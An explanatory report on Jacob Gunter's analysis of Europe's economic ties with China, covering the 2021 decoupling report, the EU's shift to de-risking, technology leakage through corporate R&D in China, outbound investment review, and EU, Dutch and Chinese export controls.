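# Jacob Gunter on EU de-risking from China, economic security and export controls

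## Jacob Gunter and Europe's turn from decoupling to de-risking, 2021–2023

Jacob Gunter is an analyst of China's economy who heads the Economy and Industry programme at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. He writes about China's industrial policy, its drive for self-reliance, and how Europe can compete with Chinese companies. According to his MERICS profile, he joined the institute with ten years of experience in China, the last four as "lead pen", or chief writer, of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (the European Chamber). The Chamber lobbies for better market access for European companies operating in China, so he wrote there from the position of firms that already had factories and customers in the country.

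In the debate about Europe's economic ties with China, decoupling means broadly separating the two economies' trade, technology, finance or data. De-risking means reducing specific dependencies and security risks while keeping most trade and investment. Some of those risks concern dual-use goods, such as advanced computer chips. These are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Governments restrict their sale abroad through export controls, which either require a licence for an export or forbid it.

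Investment can also carry technology across borders. Governments use inbound investment screening to review foreign purchases of domestic companies. In June 2023, for example, the Dutch government examined the takeover of Nowi, a chip startup in Delft, by the Chinese-owned firm Nexperia. Governments use outbound investment screening to review investments that domestic companies make abroad, to stop sensitive technology from leaving with them.

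### The 2021 report on decoupling

While at the Chamber, Gunter co-wrote *Decoupling: Severed Ties and Patchwork Globalisation* with Cañada Amela, Groot Haar and others. It was published on 14 January 2021. Four of its nine authors, including Gunter, worked for the Chamber and five for MERICS. He and Caroline Meinhardt of MERICS presented the trade chapter in the European Chamber's podcast *Decoupling Report Series*. He also discussed digital decoupling with co-authors Rebecca Arcesati and John Lee in a podcast in MERICS's *Decoupling Shorts* series. The findings are the joint work of all nine authors, but Gunter was publicly linked with these two parts.

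The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (2021) based its full report on surveys of companies and dozens of interviews. Of its more than 1,700 members, 120 answered a general survey in autumn 2020. Four smaller surveys of specialised working groups drew between 13 and 30 replies each. These small samples make the percentages less reliable, and the answers recorded what managers expected more often than what had already happened to them. In total, 51 per cent reported some harm from decoupling at the time, and 72 per cent expected harm in future. When the Chamber asked members to rank nine business challenges, decoupling came last, behind the slowing world economy, the pandemic and rising labour costs.

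The authors divided decoupling into nine "layers" under four headings: political and financial (macro), supply chains and critical inputs (trade), research and standards (innovation), and data governance, network equipment and telecommunications services (digital). The survey had used a slightly different list of eight, which the authors rearranged after the interviews. Members' expectations for the survey's eight layers were as follows.

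| Kind of decoupling | Expect harm | Of which significant | Expect no impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital and telecommunications | 85% | 34% | 12% |
| Data governance | 76% | 24% | 16% |
| Financial | 70% | 23% | 23% |
| Supply chains | 68% | 23% | 23% |
| Standards | 68% | 15% | 22% |
| Self-sufficiency | 64% | 15% | 26% |
| Political | 59% | 12% | 34% |
| Critical inputs | 49% | 15% | 42% |

The authors' ranking of what was urgent differs from these figures. They placed critical inputs, last in the table, among the most pressing concerns, and finance, third in the table, among the moderate ones. They reasoned that a count of affected companies shows little about how badly each would suffer. A carmaker that loses its supply of chips may have to stop production, while a bank that can no longer send employee data out of China has a smaller problem. That seems right, but it means the ranking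 depends more on interviews and judgement than on the survey.

In its press release, the European Chamber (2021) reported as its main finding that the trade war between the United States and China had "largely failed" to force firms back to their home countries, while the technology war was doing real damage. The trade war began in 2018, when the Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods and China retaliated with its own. In the technology war, the United States cut off Chinese companies such as the telecommunications firm Huawei from American chips and software.

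Tariffs failed because large companies could avoid them. European multinationals had spent a decade on localisation, moving suppliers and production into the country where they sell, and many of those interviewed sourced 80 to 90 per cent of their supplies for the Chinese market inside China. A tariff has little effect on such a business. Other companies rerouted their goods. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China describes a manufacturer that had served Japan, South Korea and Taiwan from a plant in Japan and the United States from plants in China. It began supplying the United States from Japan and the Asian markets from China, so its American customers no longer bought Chinese exports. Tariffs hit smaller firms much harder because they depended more on foreign suppliers and had fewer resources to replace them.

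When a company could not avoid the tariff, the side with no alternative bore the cost. A factory in China that assembles syringes can easily replace an American supplier, so the supplier has to cut its price or lose the order. A factory that assembles MRI scanners needs parts that very few firms make, so it will probably have to pay the tariff itself.

The same logic explains why the authors feared export controls more than tariffs. A tariff raises the price of a part, but a ban on a part with no substitute can stop production. By critical inputs, they mainly meant such goods as semiconductors, software and rare earths, a group of metals used in many high-technology products. Most members of the working groups surveyed on this imported 15 per cent or less of their components by value. Even so, 27 per cent of the 16 respondents, or about four companies, said their products relied on American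 chips or software that had no alternative. A maker of industrial tools said in an interview that losing a single American processor would in effect close its business in China.

In early 2021 this was still mostly a fear, and the authors acknowledged that few European companies had lost access to critical inputs. Most European chipmakers could still supply Huawei, because American content made up less than a quarter of their products' value, the threshold in one of the American rules. Another rule, which Washington tightened in 2020, covered goods made for Huawei with American software, technology or equipment, and it already restricted some European suppliers. Most of the damage already visible was in digital technology. China demanded "autonomous and controllable" technology, a phrase that in practice favoured domestic suppliers, and Cañada Amela and colleagues reported that European makers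 of network equipment were squeezed out of the market. The American government wanted Chinese components out of its networks. Firms outside telecommunications were also affected, because machines and cars increasingly come with online services. To offer cloud services in China, a European company had to form a joint venture with a Chinese one, and the resulting product often did not work with the company's systems elsewhere.

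Companies saw two ways to cope with decoupling. One was to run dual systems, with separate supply chains and research operations for China and the rest of the world. The other was a flexible architecture, in which a firm develops common parts once and changes the politically sensitive parts for each market. Both sacrifice economies of scale. Some firms with small sales in China said they might have to leave if decoupling continued unchecked.

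Because of these costs, the report advised companies to set up a task force at headquarters, map the measures that could hit them or their suppliers and customers in each jurisdiction, and work out what each of the two strategies would cost. Most of those interviewed had checked their own supplies but not those of their business partners. The report also advised governments to calculate the cost of their own measures, build common rules with other countries for new technologies, and restrict only the links in a supply chain that create a security risk. Joerg Wuttke, then the Chamber's president, went further in the press release and called for a return to "closer global economic integration". His call was unsurprising for a business association and more hopeful than the report, which found no sign that decoupling would reverse.

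The authors blamed China as well as Washington. In their account, China had practised selective decoupling since the start of its reforms, admitting foreign firms where it needed their technology and keeping them out where it wanted national champions. In high-speed rail, for instance, foreign companies had to hand over technology in return for market access, and once Chinese firms could build the trains themselves, state procurement excluded the foreign ones. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China quotes an article of November 2020 in which President Xi Jinping called for making international supply chains more dependent on China, as a "powerful countermeasure and deterrence" against foreigners who might cut off supplies.

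### The Commission adopts de-risking

Two years later Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted Xi in almost the same words. She was speaking in Brussels on 30 March 2023 to an audience invited by MERICS and another think tank, the European Policy Centre. In *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations* (2023), she argued that China had left the era of "reform and opening" for one of security and control, and that Beijing used other countries' dependence to get its way. Her examples included Chinese retaliation against Lithuania over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. She still rejected decoupling as "neither viable – nor in Europe's interest". China took 9 per cent of the EU's goods exports and supplied more than 20 per cent of its goods imports, and she said most of this trade carried no particular risk.

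Von der Leyen proposed to "de-risk – not de-couple", combining diplomacy with a four-part economic programme. The EU would make its industry more competitive and less reliant on single suppliers; it bought 98 per cent of its rare earths and 97 per cent of its lithium from China. It would use its existing trade and security tools faster and more boldly. It might add new ones for sensitive technologies, including a targeted instrument on outbound investment. It would also align its policy with that of partner countries. She also wanted to reassess the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment, a treaty that the EU and China had finished negotiating in 2020.

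The programme became policy on 20 June 2023 with the European Commission's *European Economic Security Strategy* (2023), issued jointly with the EU's foreign policy chief. It distinguishes four kinds of risk:

- risks to the resilience of supply chains, including energy supply
- risks to the physical and cyber security of critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and undersea cables
- risks to technology security, including technology leakage, the unwanted transfer of sensitive know-how to foreign firms or states
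- the weaponisation of economic dependencies, or economic coercion, in which another country restricts trade or investment to force a change of policy

The Commission grouped its responses under three headings. "Promote" covers efforts to make the EU more competitive, such as support for chip production and raw materials. "Protect" covers defensive tools such as investment screening, export controls and the new Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows countermeasures as a last resort. "Partner" covers cooperation with other countries, from trade agreements to the G7. Every measure was meant to be proportionate to the level of risk and precise about the goods or sectors it targeted. The Commission called the new risks "narrow but critical" and wanted to preserve the great majority of Europe's economic links.

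Much of the strategy was a timetable. The Commission promised a list of dual-use technologies for risk assessment by September 2023 and proposals on export controls and outbound investment by the end of the year. In *The Push for U.S.-EU Convergence on Economic Security Policy*, Eric Meyers and William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the strategy was non-binding. They added that it never names China, although its references to "destinations of concern" with civil-military fusion, the pooling of civilian and military technology, left little doubt that the Commission meant China.

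The Commission could also carry out only part of the programme itself. CSIS's *Developing an Economic Security Strategy* describes the EU as a hybrid in which the Commission has direct authority over trade, competition and some aspects of foreign direct investment, but shares external relations and defence with the 27 member states or leaves them to the states entirely. The Commission can therefore impose duties on unfairly priced imports or act against foreign subsidies. An EU regulation also lets the Commission and governments exchange information and raise concerns about inbound investments, and they had reviewed more than 1,000 transactions since October 2020. Member states do the screening, however, and in mid-2023 six of them had none.

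Export controls on dual-use goods fall under a common EU regulation, but the European Commission conceded that decisions on implementing and enforcing them lay mainly with national governments. Outbound investment policy was also "firmly under the purview" of member states, according to *Restricting Technology Leakage*, a 2023 paper from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP).

Divided powers led to uneven export controls. In June 2023 the Dutch government announced restrictions on exports of chip-making machines and offered them as a model for others. Germany had so far not controlled exports of the lasers and optics used in those machines, a gap that CSIS thought could undermine the Dutch policy. In February, MERICS analyst Francesca Ghiretti had proposed a modest remedy in *From opportunity to risk* (Ghiretti 2023). Ghiretti found that responsibility for economic security was scattered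 across the EU's institutions and recommended a dedicated unit in the Commission, with a head to coordinate the work.

Ghiretti also wrote MERICS's commentary on the strategy, which appeared in *Europe China 360°* (2023) five days before the strategy's release. She defended the decision to keep the strategy neutral between countries, which meant that it would concern China only where China threatened European economic security, and that other states could become targets later. She also wanted the EU to work out the cost of each remedy, such as bringing a supply chain home, before choosing its priorities. That summer she hosted or appeared in MERICS's podcasts on de-risking, the last of which was *The EU and de-risking, with Francesca Ghiretti*. Gunter appeared in the same podcast on 12 October 2023, but according to podm8's episode list, he discussed China's economic trajectory with Bert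 Hofman. There is no known substantial statement by Gunter on the strategy from 2023. Neither Ghiretti's views nor a report he had co-written for a different employer more than two years earlier is evidence of what he thought of it.

### What the 2021 diagnosis anticipated and what it missed

The report and the strategy overlap in several places. The nine authors recognised that China meant to use foreign dependence as leverage, and they named rare earths as a weak point for Europe. They expected "targeted European measures" for such inputs, and in March 2023 the Commission proposed a Critical Raw Materials Act. Their demand that governments restrict only the risky links of a supply chain is close to the Commission's tests of proportionality and precision. They also asked for an "EU solidarity mechanism" to coordinate member states when European companies came under political pressure, a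 problem that the Anti-Coercion Instrument addresses more forcefully. These similarities don't show that the Commission took its ideas from the report, since others were making similar arguments.

In 2021 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China underestimated how far the politics would move. It predicted that Europe's debate about overdependence would have only limited impact on business conduct "for the foreseeable future", and it urged the EU to conclude the investment agreement that von der Leyen later proposed to reassess. The politics changed mainly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the Chamber could hardly have foreseen. In a judgement published by MERICS, Ghiretti held that the loss of Russian gas, more than anything China had done, put economic security at the centre of European policy. Business conduct may not have changed as much as policy did. DGAP's *China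 "De-risking"* warned in June 2023 that firms drive trade and investment, and that some might carry on as before because they expected governments to rescue them in a crisis.

The larger omission is outbound investment. The opening chapter of the 2021 report lists the EU's new defensive measures as inbound screening, security rules for 5G networks and stronger export controls, but does not include a review of European companies' own investments abroad. This is understandable from the companies' side, because localisation in China had helped them withstand the tariffs and the pandemic, and many wanted more of it. The Commission, by contrast, was asking in 2023 whether European capital and expertise could strengthen a foreign military. The report had described a separate research operation for China as one costly way for a firm to survive decoupling, but in a field such as advanced chips or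 quantum computing, such an operation could also allow sensitive know-how to leave Europe.

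## Technology leakage and outbound investment, 2023–2025

After moving to MERICS, Gunter turned to the research that European companies do in China. Over three reports, each written with a colleague, he argued that localisation once benefited both the companies and Europe but now often benefits only the companies.

The earliest report is *China's innovation system and the localization dilemma*, published by MERICS with the European Chamber in April 2023. Gunter wrote it with Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, who heads the institute's programme on science, technology and innovation. It examines how European companies organised their research and development (R&D) in China to limit risks and stay competitive. The dilemma is that Chinese incentives make it attractive to do more R&D in the country, but this makes it easier for Chinese competitors to acquire the companies' know-how.

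Six months later, Gunter and another colleague, Max Zenglein, argued in *The party knows best* (Zenglein and Gunter 2023) that Xi Jinping cares less than his predecessors did about whether a company is state-owned or private, and assigns companies roles according to their strategic relevance. "Tech-gap closers" supply technology that China lacks, while "economic baseline holders" mainly provide jobs and taxes. Foreign companies have roles too, and the paper lists BASF, Exxon Mobil and Tesla as "known foreign gems", technology providers that could leave the country and that the party controls only lightly.

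In Zenglein and Gunter's account, China opens parts of its market to become self-reliant. Washington can cut off imports more easily than the output of a factory in Guangdong, which is under Chinese jurisdiction. When BASF and Exxon Mobil each announced a $10 billion chemical plant in Guangdong in 2018, Beijing allowed both to own their plants outright, a concession they call unprecedented. They add that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, could "effectively name [its] price" for moving its most advanced production to China if foreign restrictions did not rule this out.

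Foreign companies are welcome in China only as long as the technology gap lasts, as the 2021 report had already shown with high-speed rail. A Chinese product can end that welcome without being the best on the market. Zenglein and Gunter point out that an electric car with a range of 200 kilometres meets most of the needs of a commuter who might otherwise buy one with 300. Once a domestic product is good enough, Beijing can steer orders towards it, and the revenue pays for further improvement.

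### The 2025 grid

Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter (2025), in *The trade-offs of innovating in China in times of global technology rivalry*, turned this idea into a grid. Germany's research ministry funded the report, the last of three on corporate innovation in China. The first two used surveys and interviews with European Chamber members. The third drew on continuing research and a two-day conference of companies, industry associations, academics and think tanks in Berlin in December 2024. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter placed technologies on the grid by informed judgement and gave no scoring rule.

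One axis of the grid shows how strategic a technology is in Beijing's eyes. The other shows whether Chinese or foreign companies lead in it. The authors divide the result into three classes, named after the parts of an aircraft:

- In "business class" are foreign companies with a large lead in a strategic technology. Beijing may offer them full ownership, cheap land, subsidies, tax breaks and better support in disputes over intellectual property.
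- In the "cargo hold" are foreign companies that have lost their lead in a strategic technology. Beijing lets them wither or pushes them out.
- In "economy class" are companies with less strategic technologies, whoever leads. Beijing is largely indifferent to them but glad of the jobs and taxes.

A company that loses its lead drops from "business class" straight to the "cargo hold", because its technology is still strategic. This can happen before its Chinese rivals have fully caught up, once Beijing decides that their technology is good enough. The paper calls this a grey zone, and it makes the timing of the drop hard for a company to predict.

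Equipment for 5G networks falls in the "cargo hold" category. In a case study for *The party knows best*, Alexander Brown of MERICS described how foreign telecommunications firms had to share intellectual property with Chinese companies such as Huawei in return for market access. Huawei later received priority in contracts in China, and by 2022 the country had more than 60 per cent of the world's 5G base stations. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter conclude from this that the European companies China pushed out tended to have moved more of their technology and R&D there. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence, because China wanted domestic suppliers for its networks on security grounds and might have excluded foreign ones however little they had localised.

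Semiconductor equipment is in the "business class" category. China still needs foreign machines, and European suppliers are well ahead in many of them. American or European rules allow some of these suppliers to export certain products to China but not to make them there. Others choose only to export because they fear losing their lead and expect the technology war to spread. In the authors' view, these companies contribute to European economic security by forgoing Chinese business, and European governments give them too little support in return. Their position is not safe either, as older types of chip are already moving towards the "cargo hold" category.

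Combustion-engine cars are in economy class. European carmakers lead in the technology, Beijing does not consider it strategic, and for decades they made large profits in China despite having to take Chinese partners. Gregor Sebastian's case study of GAC-Toyota, also in *The party knows best*, suggests how such a business may end. Beijing once wanted Toyota's know-how, but then promoted electric vehicles and excluded hybrids from the favoured category, for fear of depending on Japanese carmakers. Sebastian expects Beijing to tolerate such joint ventures for their jobs and taxes until they are phased out, so a company in economy class can still lose its market even though it is protected from expulsion.

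Cars are hard to place in the grid. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter count electric vehicles among the successes of China's playbook, alongside high-speed rail and 5G, yet they treat cars as less strategic. They partly resolve this by separating cars from their components, since batteries and connected-vehicle systems matter more to Beijing. A carmaker can therefore be in several parts of the grid at once, and its position may change as cars become more digital.

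### Why the interests of companies and Europe diverged

European companies first exported to China, then made some of their products there, then most of them, and finally moved R&D there as well. At each stage they told their governments that this was good for Europe because larger global sales would support more of the valuable work at home, such as engineering, research and management. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter accept that this argument was convincing while Chinese factories depended on European components and know-how.

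Some companies silo their China business, running it separately so that it and the rest of the company can each continue without the other. The authors find this mostly in less strategic industries, where companies consider China too important to leave and want protection from future restrictions. R&D in China is part of that protection because a ban on transferring know-how, unlike a ban on components, leaves the Chinese branch with what it already has, and its own engineers can develop it further. But a branch built to survive without Europe also buys less from Europe. The authors say government officials repeatedly asked them, "what good is that for European citizens?"

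The report cites two surveys. In a 2024 survey by Asia Growth Partners, 61 per cent of respondents were investing more in innovation programmes in China and 24 per cent were investing less. In the European Chamber's Business Confidence Survey 2024, produced with the consultancy Roland Berger, 41 per cent of respondents reported some form of decoupling between their China operations and headquarters over the previous two years. The surveys had different groups of respondents, so the figures don't show that the same companies are both investing more in innovation in China and decoupling. "Some form" of decoupling could also mean anything from a separate computer system to a separate supply chain. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter offer an explanation for the divergence but do not estimate how much research or how many component orders Europe has lost.

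Siloing also causes problems for companies. The authors quote the Chamber's 2024 position paper, which reports misunderstandings between Chinese branches and headquarters, slower operations and missed projects. Many of the companies interviewed had relied on local staff for China expertise, and those employees' decisions might not suit the company as a whole. The authors recommend sending more employees from headquarters to China and promoting Chinese managers to headquarters.

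Localisation also fails to protect companies from overcapacity, meaning production capacity well above what demand can absorb at profitable prices. In the Asia Growth Partners survey, 95 per cent of respondents felt high pressure from local competitors on price, but only 11 per cent felt it on quality. Foreign companies therefore seem to have kept much of their lead in quality. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter warn that falling margins could leave these companies without the money to maintain that lead, first in China and later elsewhere.

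Their remedy for the divergence is a "grand bargain". Governments would offer general deregulation and targeted industrial policy for strategic sectors; companies also want cheaper energy. In return, companies would think "less as multinational and more as European companies" about China. They devote one paragraph to the idea, present it as a possibility, and do not specify what a company would have to give up or who would check that it did. General deregulation would be a weak incentive, because a company that ignored its side of the deal would benefit anyway. Conditional subsidies would work better. The bargain would be easiest to strike with makers of chip equipment, who already limit their presence in China, and hardest with carmakers, many of whom believe they need Chinese research to catch up in electric vehicles.

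### The EU's outbound review

The European Commission treated the same activity as a military security issue. Its *White Paper on Outbound Investments* appeared on 24 January 2024, a few weeks later than promised in the 2023 strategy. It contained an information-gathering plan instead of a screening law. The law firm Linklaters, in *The long and complex road to EU outbound investment screening*, expected no policy response before autumn 2025.

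The Commission had reason to think that outbound investment was a gap in its defences. A company subject to dual-use controls might still pass on related know-how by investing abroad. A company that inbound screening had protected from a risky buyer could still share its technology with that buyer through a venture in the buyer's country. Nobody was monitoring such deals systematically.

It knew very little about how often this happened. A commercial database listed about 12,800 mergers and acquisitions by EU companies in other countries from 2013 to 2022, worth roughly €1.4 trillion, although it had values for only half of them. The United States and Britain accounted for at least half of the deals and about 70 per cent of the capital. The database left out greenfield investments, in which a company sets up a new business abroad. Such data would miss projects like BASF's plant in Guangdong,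 and new plants and laboratories are central to Gunter's argument.

A year later, on 15 January 2025, the Commission asked member states to fill the gap. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025) covers three technologies:

- semiconductors, from design software and materials to manufacturing equipment and packaging
- artificial intelligence, limited to generative systems that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, that learned largely from biological data, or that are meant for biotechnology, space or defence
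- quantum computing, communications and sensing

The white paper had also proposed biotechnology as a separate field. The Commission dropped it, together with a suggestion that governments might monitor research cooperation and the movement of specialists even where no investment was involved. It also shortened the look-back period. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)24* (2024) proposed that governments assess deals completed since 1 January 2019. The Recommendation changed the date to 1 January 2021, though governments may go further back for deals of particular concern.

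The review covers mergers, acquisitions that bring influence over a company, new businesses, joint ventures, and transfers of assets such as patents or know-how. It includes venture capital when the investor has experience in one of the three fields and also provides help such as management advice or contacts. It also covers investments made through a subsidiary or a company in another country. It excludes passive financial investments and ordinary bank lending. For each deal, governments are to record the parties, the technology, the approximate value, any research agreements and any public funding, and then assess the risk.

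None of this binds the member states, and the Commission let them decide whether companies must provide the information or may volunteer it. It asked for a progress update by 15 July 2025 and a full report by 30 June 2026. It is unclear what the governments concluded or what the Commission has done with their reports. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Commission's New Outbound Investment Recommendation* suggested that the exercise might prepare the ground for a binding regulation, but the Commission stated that the exercise did not prejudge whether new measures were needed.

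The EU has gone further on inbound investment. A new regulation that took effect on 16 July 2026 obliges every member state to screen foreign investments in a common list of sensitive fields, including semiconductors and quantum technology, as Gao reported in *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. All 27 member states had a screening system when the regulation took effect.

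In early 2025, the American outbound investment programme was already stricter than the EU's. The United States restricted investments in certain China-affiliated companies working on semiconductors, microelectronics, quantum technology and artificial intelligence, according to Sidley's *EU Addresses Technology Leakage Through Outbound Investment Monitoring* (2025). The EU's list of technologies was similar, but the EU was only collecting information. Its review names no target country. Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU Commission urges Member States to review outbound investments* (2025) notes that governments may still concentrate on higher-risk countries. In practice, they could therefore look mainly at China.

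### Would screening help?

Business associations opposed even the monitoring. Agence Europe's *Private sector united against controls on outward investments* reports that about 15 associations, including some from Finland, Austria and France, unanimously rejected the monitoring in their responses to the Commission's 2024 consultation. The Commission, however, wrote in the Recommendation that respondents "agreed that there is a need to assess potential risks". Both accounts may be accurate, since an association can accept that risks deserve study and still object to reporting its members' deals, but the Commission's summary gives little sense of the resistance. The lawyers writing for Wolters Kluwer also objected that tighter regulation of outbound investment could undermine free trade and the free movement of capital.

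Supporters of screening face a harder question about how much existing export controls leave uncovered. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU takes time to ready outbound investment control toolkit* described a "double regulatory vacuum", because neither the dual-use rules nor inbound screening govern outbound investment. The dual-use regulation does, however, apply to technology and technical assistance as well as goods, so a chip-equipment maker that sends controlled designs to its own Chinese subsidiary may already need a licence. The controls do not cover know-how that is too new or too general to be listed, or the money, contacts and management skill that an investor brings. Governments could close some of this gap by extending the lists, and the Commission itself wanted them to use existing tools first.

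The case for a review is stronger than the case for a screening law because the Commission identified a real legal gap but had no data on how much sensitive technology had left through it. Governments cannot find out without collecting information, which the associations opposed.

Even a strict screening law with the same scope would address only part of the problem Gunter and his co-authors describe. It would cover semiconductor equipment, where the companies' caution already serves Europe's interests. It would not cover combustion engines or most of a carmaker's research in China, where siloing has gone further, and it would cover 5G equipment mainly through the chips inside it. The scope is limited in this way because the Commission wanted to keep European technology out of foreign weapons and intelligence systems. The grand bargain is better suited to the separate aim of preserving industrial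 work in Europe.

Gunter has made no known proposal for outbound screening. In the 2025 report, he and Groenewegen-Lau mention "more investment screening" once, in a sentence on how Europe has begun to respond to China's lack of reciprocity, without specifying whether they mean inbound or outbound. They neither endorse nor criticise the Commission's review. For sensitive technologies, they call on governments to consider "specific export controls" and to rethink industrial policy. Supporters of screening can find a reason in their analysis to worry about research in China, but opponents can also cite it, since many of the companies with the most sensitive technology already keep it at home.

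## Export controls and Europe's position between the United States and China, 2023–2026

In 2025, Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter asked governments to consider "specific export controls". These would become part of a system in which the EU keeps the main list of controlled goods and member states decide on licences. The United States also influences which goods can be exported, because many European high-technology products contain American parts or depend on American tools.

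### How an EU export licence works

The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). Going by the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a company that wants to sell a product to a customer in China has to work through these steps:

1. It looks for the product on the common list in Annex I, which runs from nuclear materials to electronics, lasers and aerospace systems. The list follows what governments have agreed in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional weapons and dual-use goods.
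2. If the product is on the list, the company applies to its national authority and states who will use the product, where and for what. An individual licence covers one end-user. A global licence can cover several products, countries and end-users. Both last for up to two years.
3. If the product is not on the list, the company may still need a licence because of the intended use, for example in chemical weapons or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. An authority can impose such a "catch-all" control by writing to a single exporter.
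4. The company also checks its government's own list. A member state may control further products for reasons of public security or human rights.

One member state's list can also take effect in another. Under Article 9 of the regulation, governments send their lists to the Commission, which publishes them together. Article 10 allows, but does not require, other member states to demand a licence for the same product, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021). The authority must inform the exporter in advance. The Commission published a new compilation in July 2026. The lists apply to every destination outside the EU's customs territory unless an entry specifies otherwise, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). A government worried about China may therefore require a licence for sales to Japan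 too, but treat the two applications differently.

### The Dutch controls on ASML

The Dutch government used a national list to restrict ASML's sales to China. Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS write that President Trump had reportedly pressed the Dutch in 2018 not to license ASML's most advanced equipment for China (in *Staying focused*, a 2025 collection by Bartsch, Fix and colleagues for the Munich Security Conference). In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted American exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and it wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls. Japan did so in May 2023 and the Netherlands on 23 June.

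The Dutch list required ASML to apply to the Dutch government for a licence to export machines that the EU's common list did not cover. MERICS's *To stand up to US pressure, Europe needs better intelligence* describes the result as a ban on selling the company's most advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines to China. These machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and American officials argued that China could use them to make chips for advanced weapons. The US government later stopped ASML from selling older machines to China too.

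American law allows the US government to restrict Dutch exports without Dutch agreement. Arcesati and Hmaidi explain that, under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it can require a foreign company to obtain an American licence for a product that contains American technology or was made with it. Most high-technology products meet one of these conditions, so the rule could in theory apply to them. A Dutch machine may therefore need permission from both the Dutch and US governments.

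The Netherlands also faced Chinese retaliation. Ten days after the Dutch decision, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals important to the chip industry. China produces around 90 per cent of the world's supply of both. In *Keeping value chains at home*, Arcesati, Chimits and Hmaidi (2024) found that Chinese exports of the unwrought metals to the Netherlands, the United States and Japan stopped once the controls took effect. Exports to other OECD countries recovered to slightly below their earlier level. This pattern strongly suggests that Beijing was punishing the three governments that had restricted exports of chip equipment.

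### The 2024 white paper and the common list

The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls*, published on 24 January 2024, argued that member states with important technologies were negotiating alone while allies asked them for new controls and the targets of those controls threatened them.

It also explained why governments had started writing their own export control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia, a member, was reportedly blocking controls on emerging technologies. The EU's list follows Wassenaar decisions, so it had fallen behind. Spain put quantum computing and 3D printing on a national list in May 2023. Lithuania prohibited exports of various machines and electronic devices in June, and Finland consulted on its own list in November.

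Article 10 did not turn these lists into a common policy. The Commission gave the example of a Spanish company that may not export a product from Spain but can sell it to a customer in another member state, who can then legally ship it out of the EU. This loophole is probably minor for ASML's machines, which ASML's engineers must install and service, but more serious for smaller goods. Other governments could copy the Spanish control, but most were using or planning to use catch-all letters instead, which leave no public record and can miss some exporters. Some governments had no power under national law to do more. A state did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, although the Commission would have to defend the list if another country challenged it at the World Trade Organization.

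The Commission made four proposals:

- add to the common list the items that Russia had blocked and the member states supported
- create a forum where senior officials could agree on common positions
- recommend that governments show each other their draft national lists and invite comments
- bring forward an evaluation of the regulation from 2026–2028 to early 2025

It also asked whether the EU needed a new legal power to adopt controls quickly outside the international groups, but did not propose one.

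The first proposal led to an update of the EU's control list in 2025. In May of that year the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items (European Commission, 2025). The Commission could then amend the list itself by delegated act, to which the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object. The update covered risks on which the international groups had failed to reach unanimity, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. It took effect on 15 November 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *EU updates dual-use control list*).

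The next update, which the EU published on 19 November 2026 according to AEB's *Check your material master*, extended controls to more of chip production. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that it adds some advanced computing chips, machines for cleaning single wafers, and equipment for developing and inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks, the stencils for printing the finest circuits.

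Russia can therefore no longer keep an item off the EU's list, but the Commission still depends on commitments from the member states. Governments can also apply the same list very differently. Arcesati reports in *Avoiding a race to the bottom* that Germany's licensed dual-use exports to China fell in both number and value between 2021 and 2024. The number of French licences stayed fairly stable, while their value doubled between 2022 and 2024 to around 16 per cent of all French exports to China. She presumes that aircraft and related goods account for most of this. The contrast may reflect what the two countries sell as much as how strictly they control exports.

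Arcesati also cites Commission data showing that authorities refused licences for 0.03 per cent of the EU's exports in 2022. The figure is weak evidence of lax licensing, because most exports need no licence and companies may not apply when they expect a refusal.

### China's own controls

European companies increasingly need Chinese licences too. Arcesati, Chimits and Hmaidi describe two parallel Chinese systems. One covers dual-use goods and resembles other countries' controls, though officials have wide discretion. The other covers civilian technology and openly serves economic security. In December 2023, for example, Beijing banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets but still allowed exports of the magnets. Foreign manufacturers could buy the magnets but would find it harder to build a competing industry.

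Companies often cannot predict Chinese decisions. From 2020 to 2023 the Swedish battery maker Northvolt could not obtain artificial graphite from China, while Chinese battery makers building plants in Hungary had no trouble getting it. Some controls are informal. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter report that Chinese electric-car makers received guidance not to invest in EU countries that had voted for tariffs on their cars.

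Until 2024 Beijing also showed some restraint. It dropped a plan to ban exports of certain solar-panel technologies after Chinese companies and experts warned that foreign competitors were already restarting production. Arcesati and colleagues concluded that China's lead was secure enough in only a few technologies for its export controls to work as well as American controls on semiconductors.

Gunter similarly said in an interview on 6 April 2025, published as Table.Media's *Trade* (2025), that China was announcing export controls without applying them at scale, partly because it could lose jobs and investment if it did. He thought controls on rare earths could cause short-term disruption, but that other countries could solve the problem by subsidising or building refineries. He saw the real danger as Beijing using its controls fully at a better moment.

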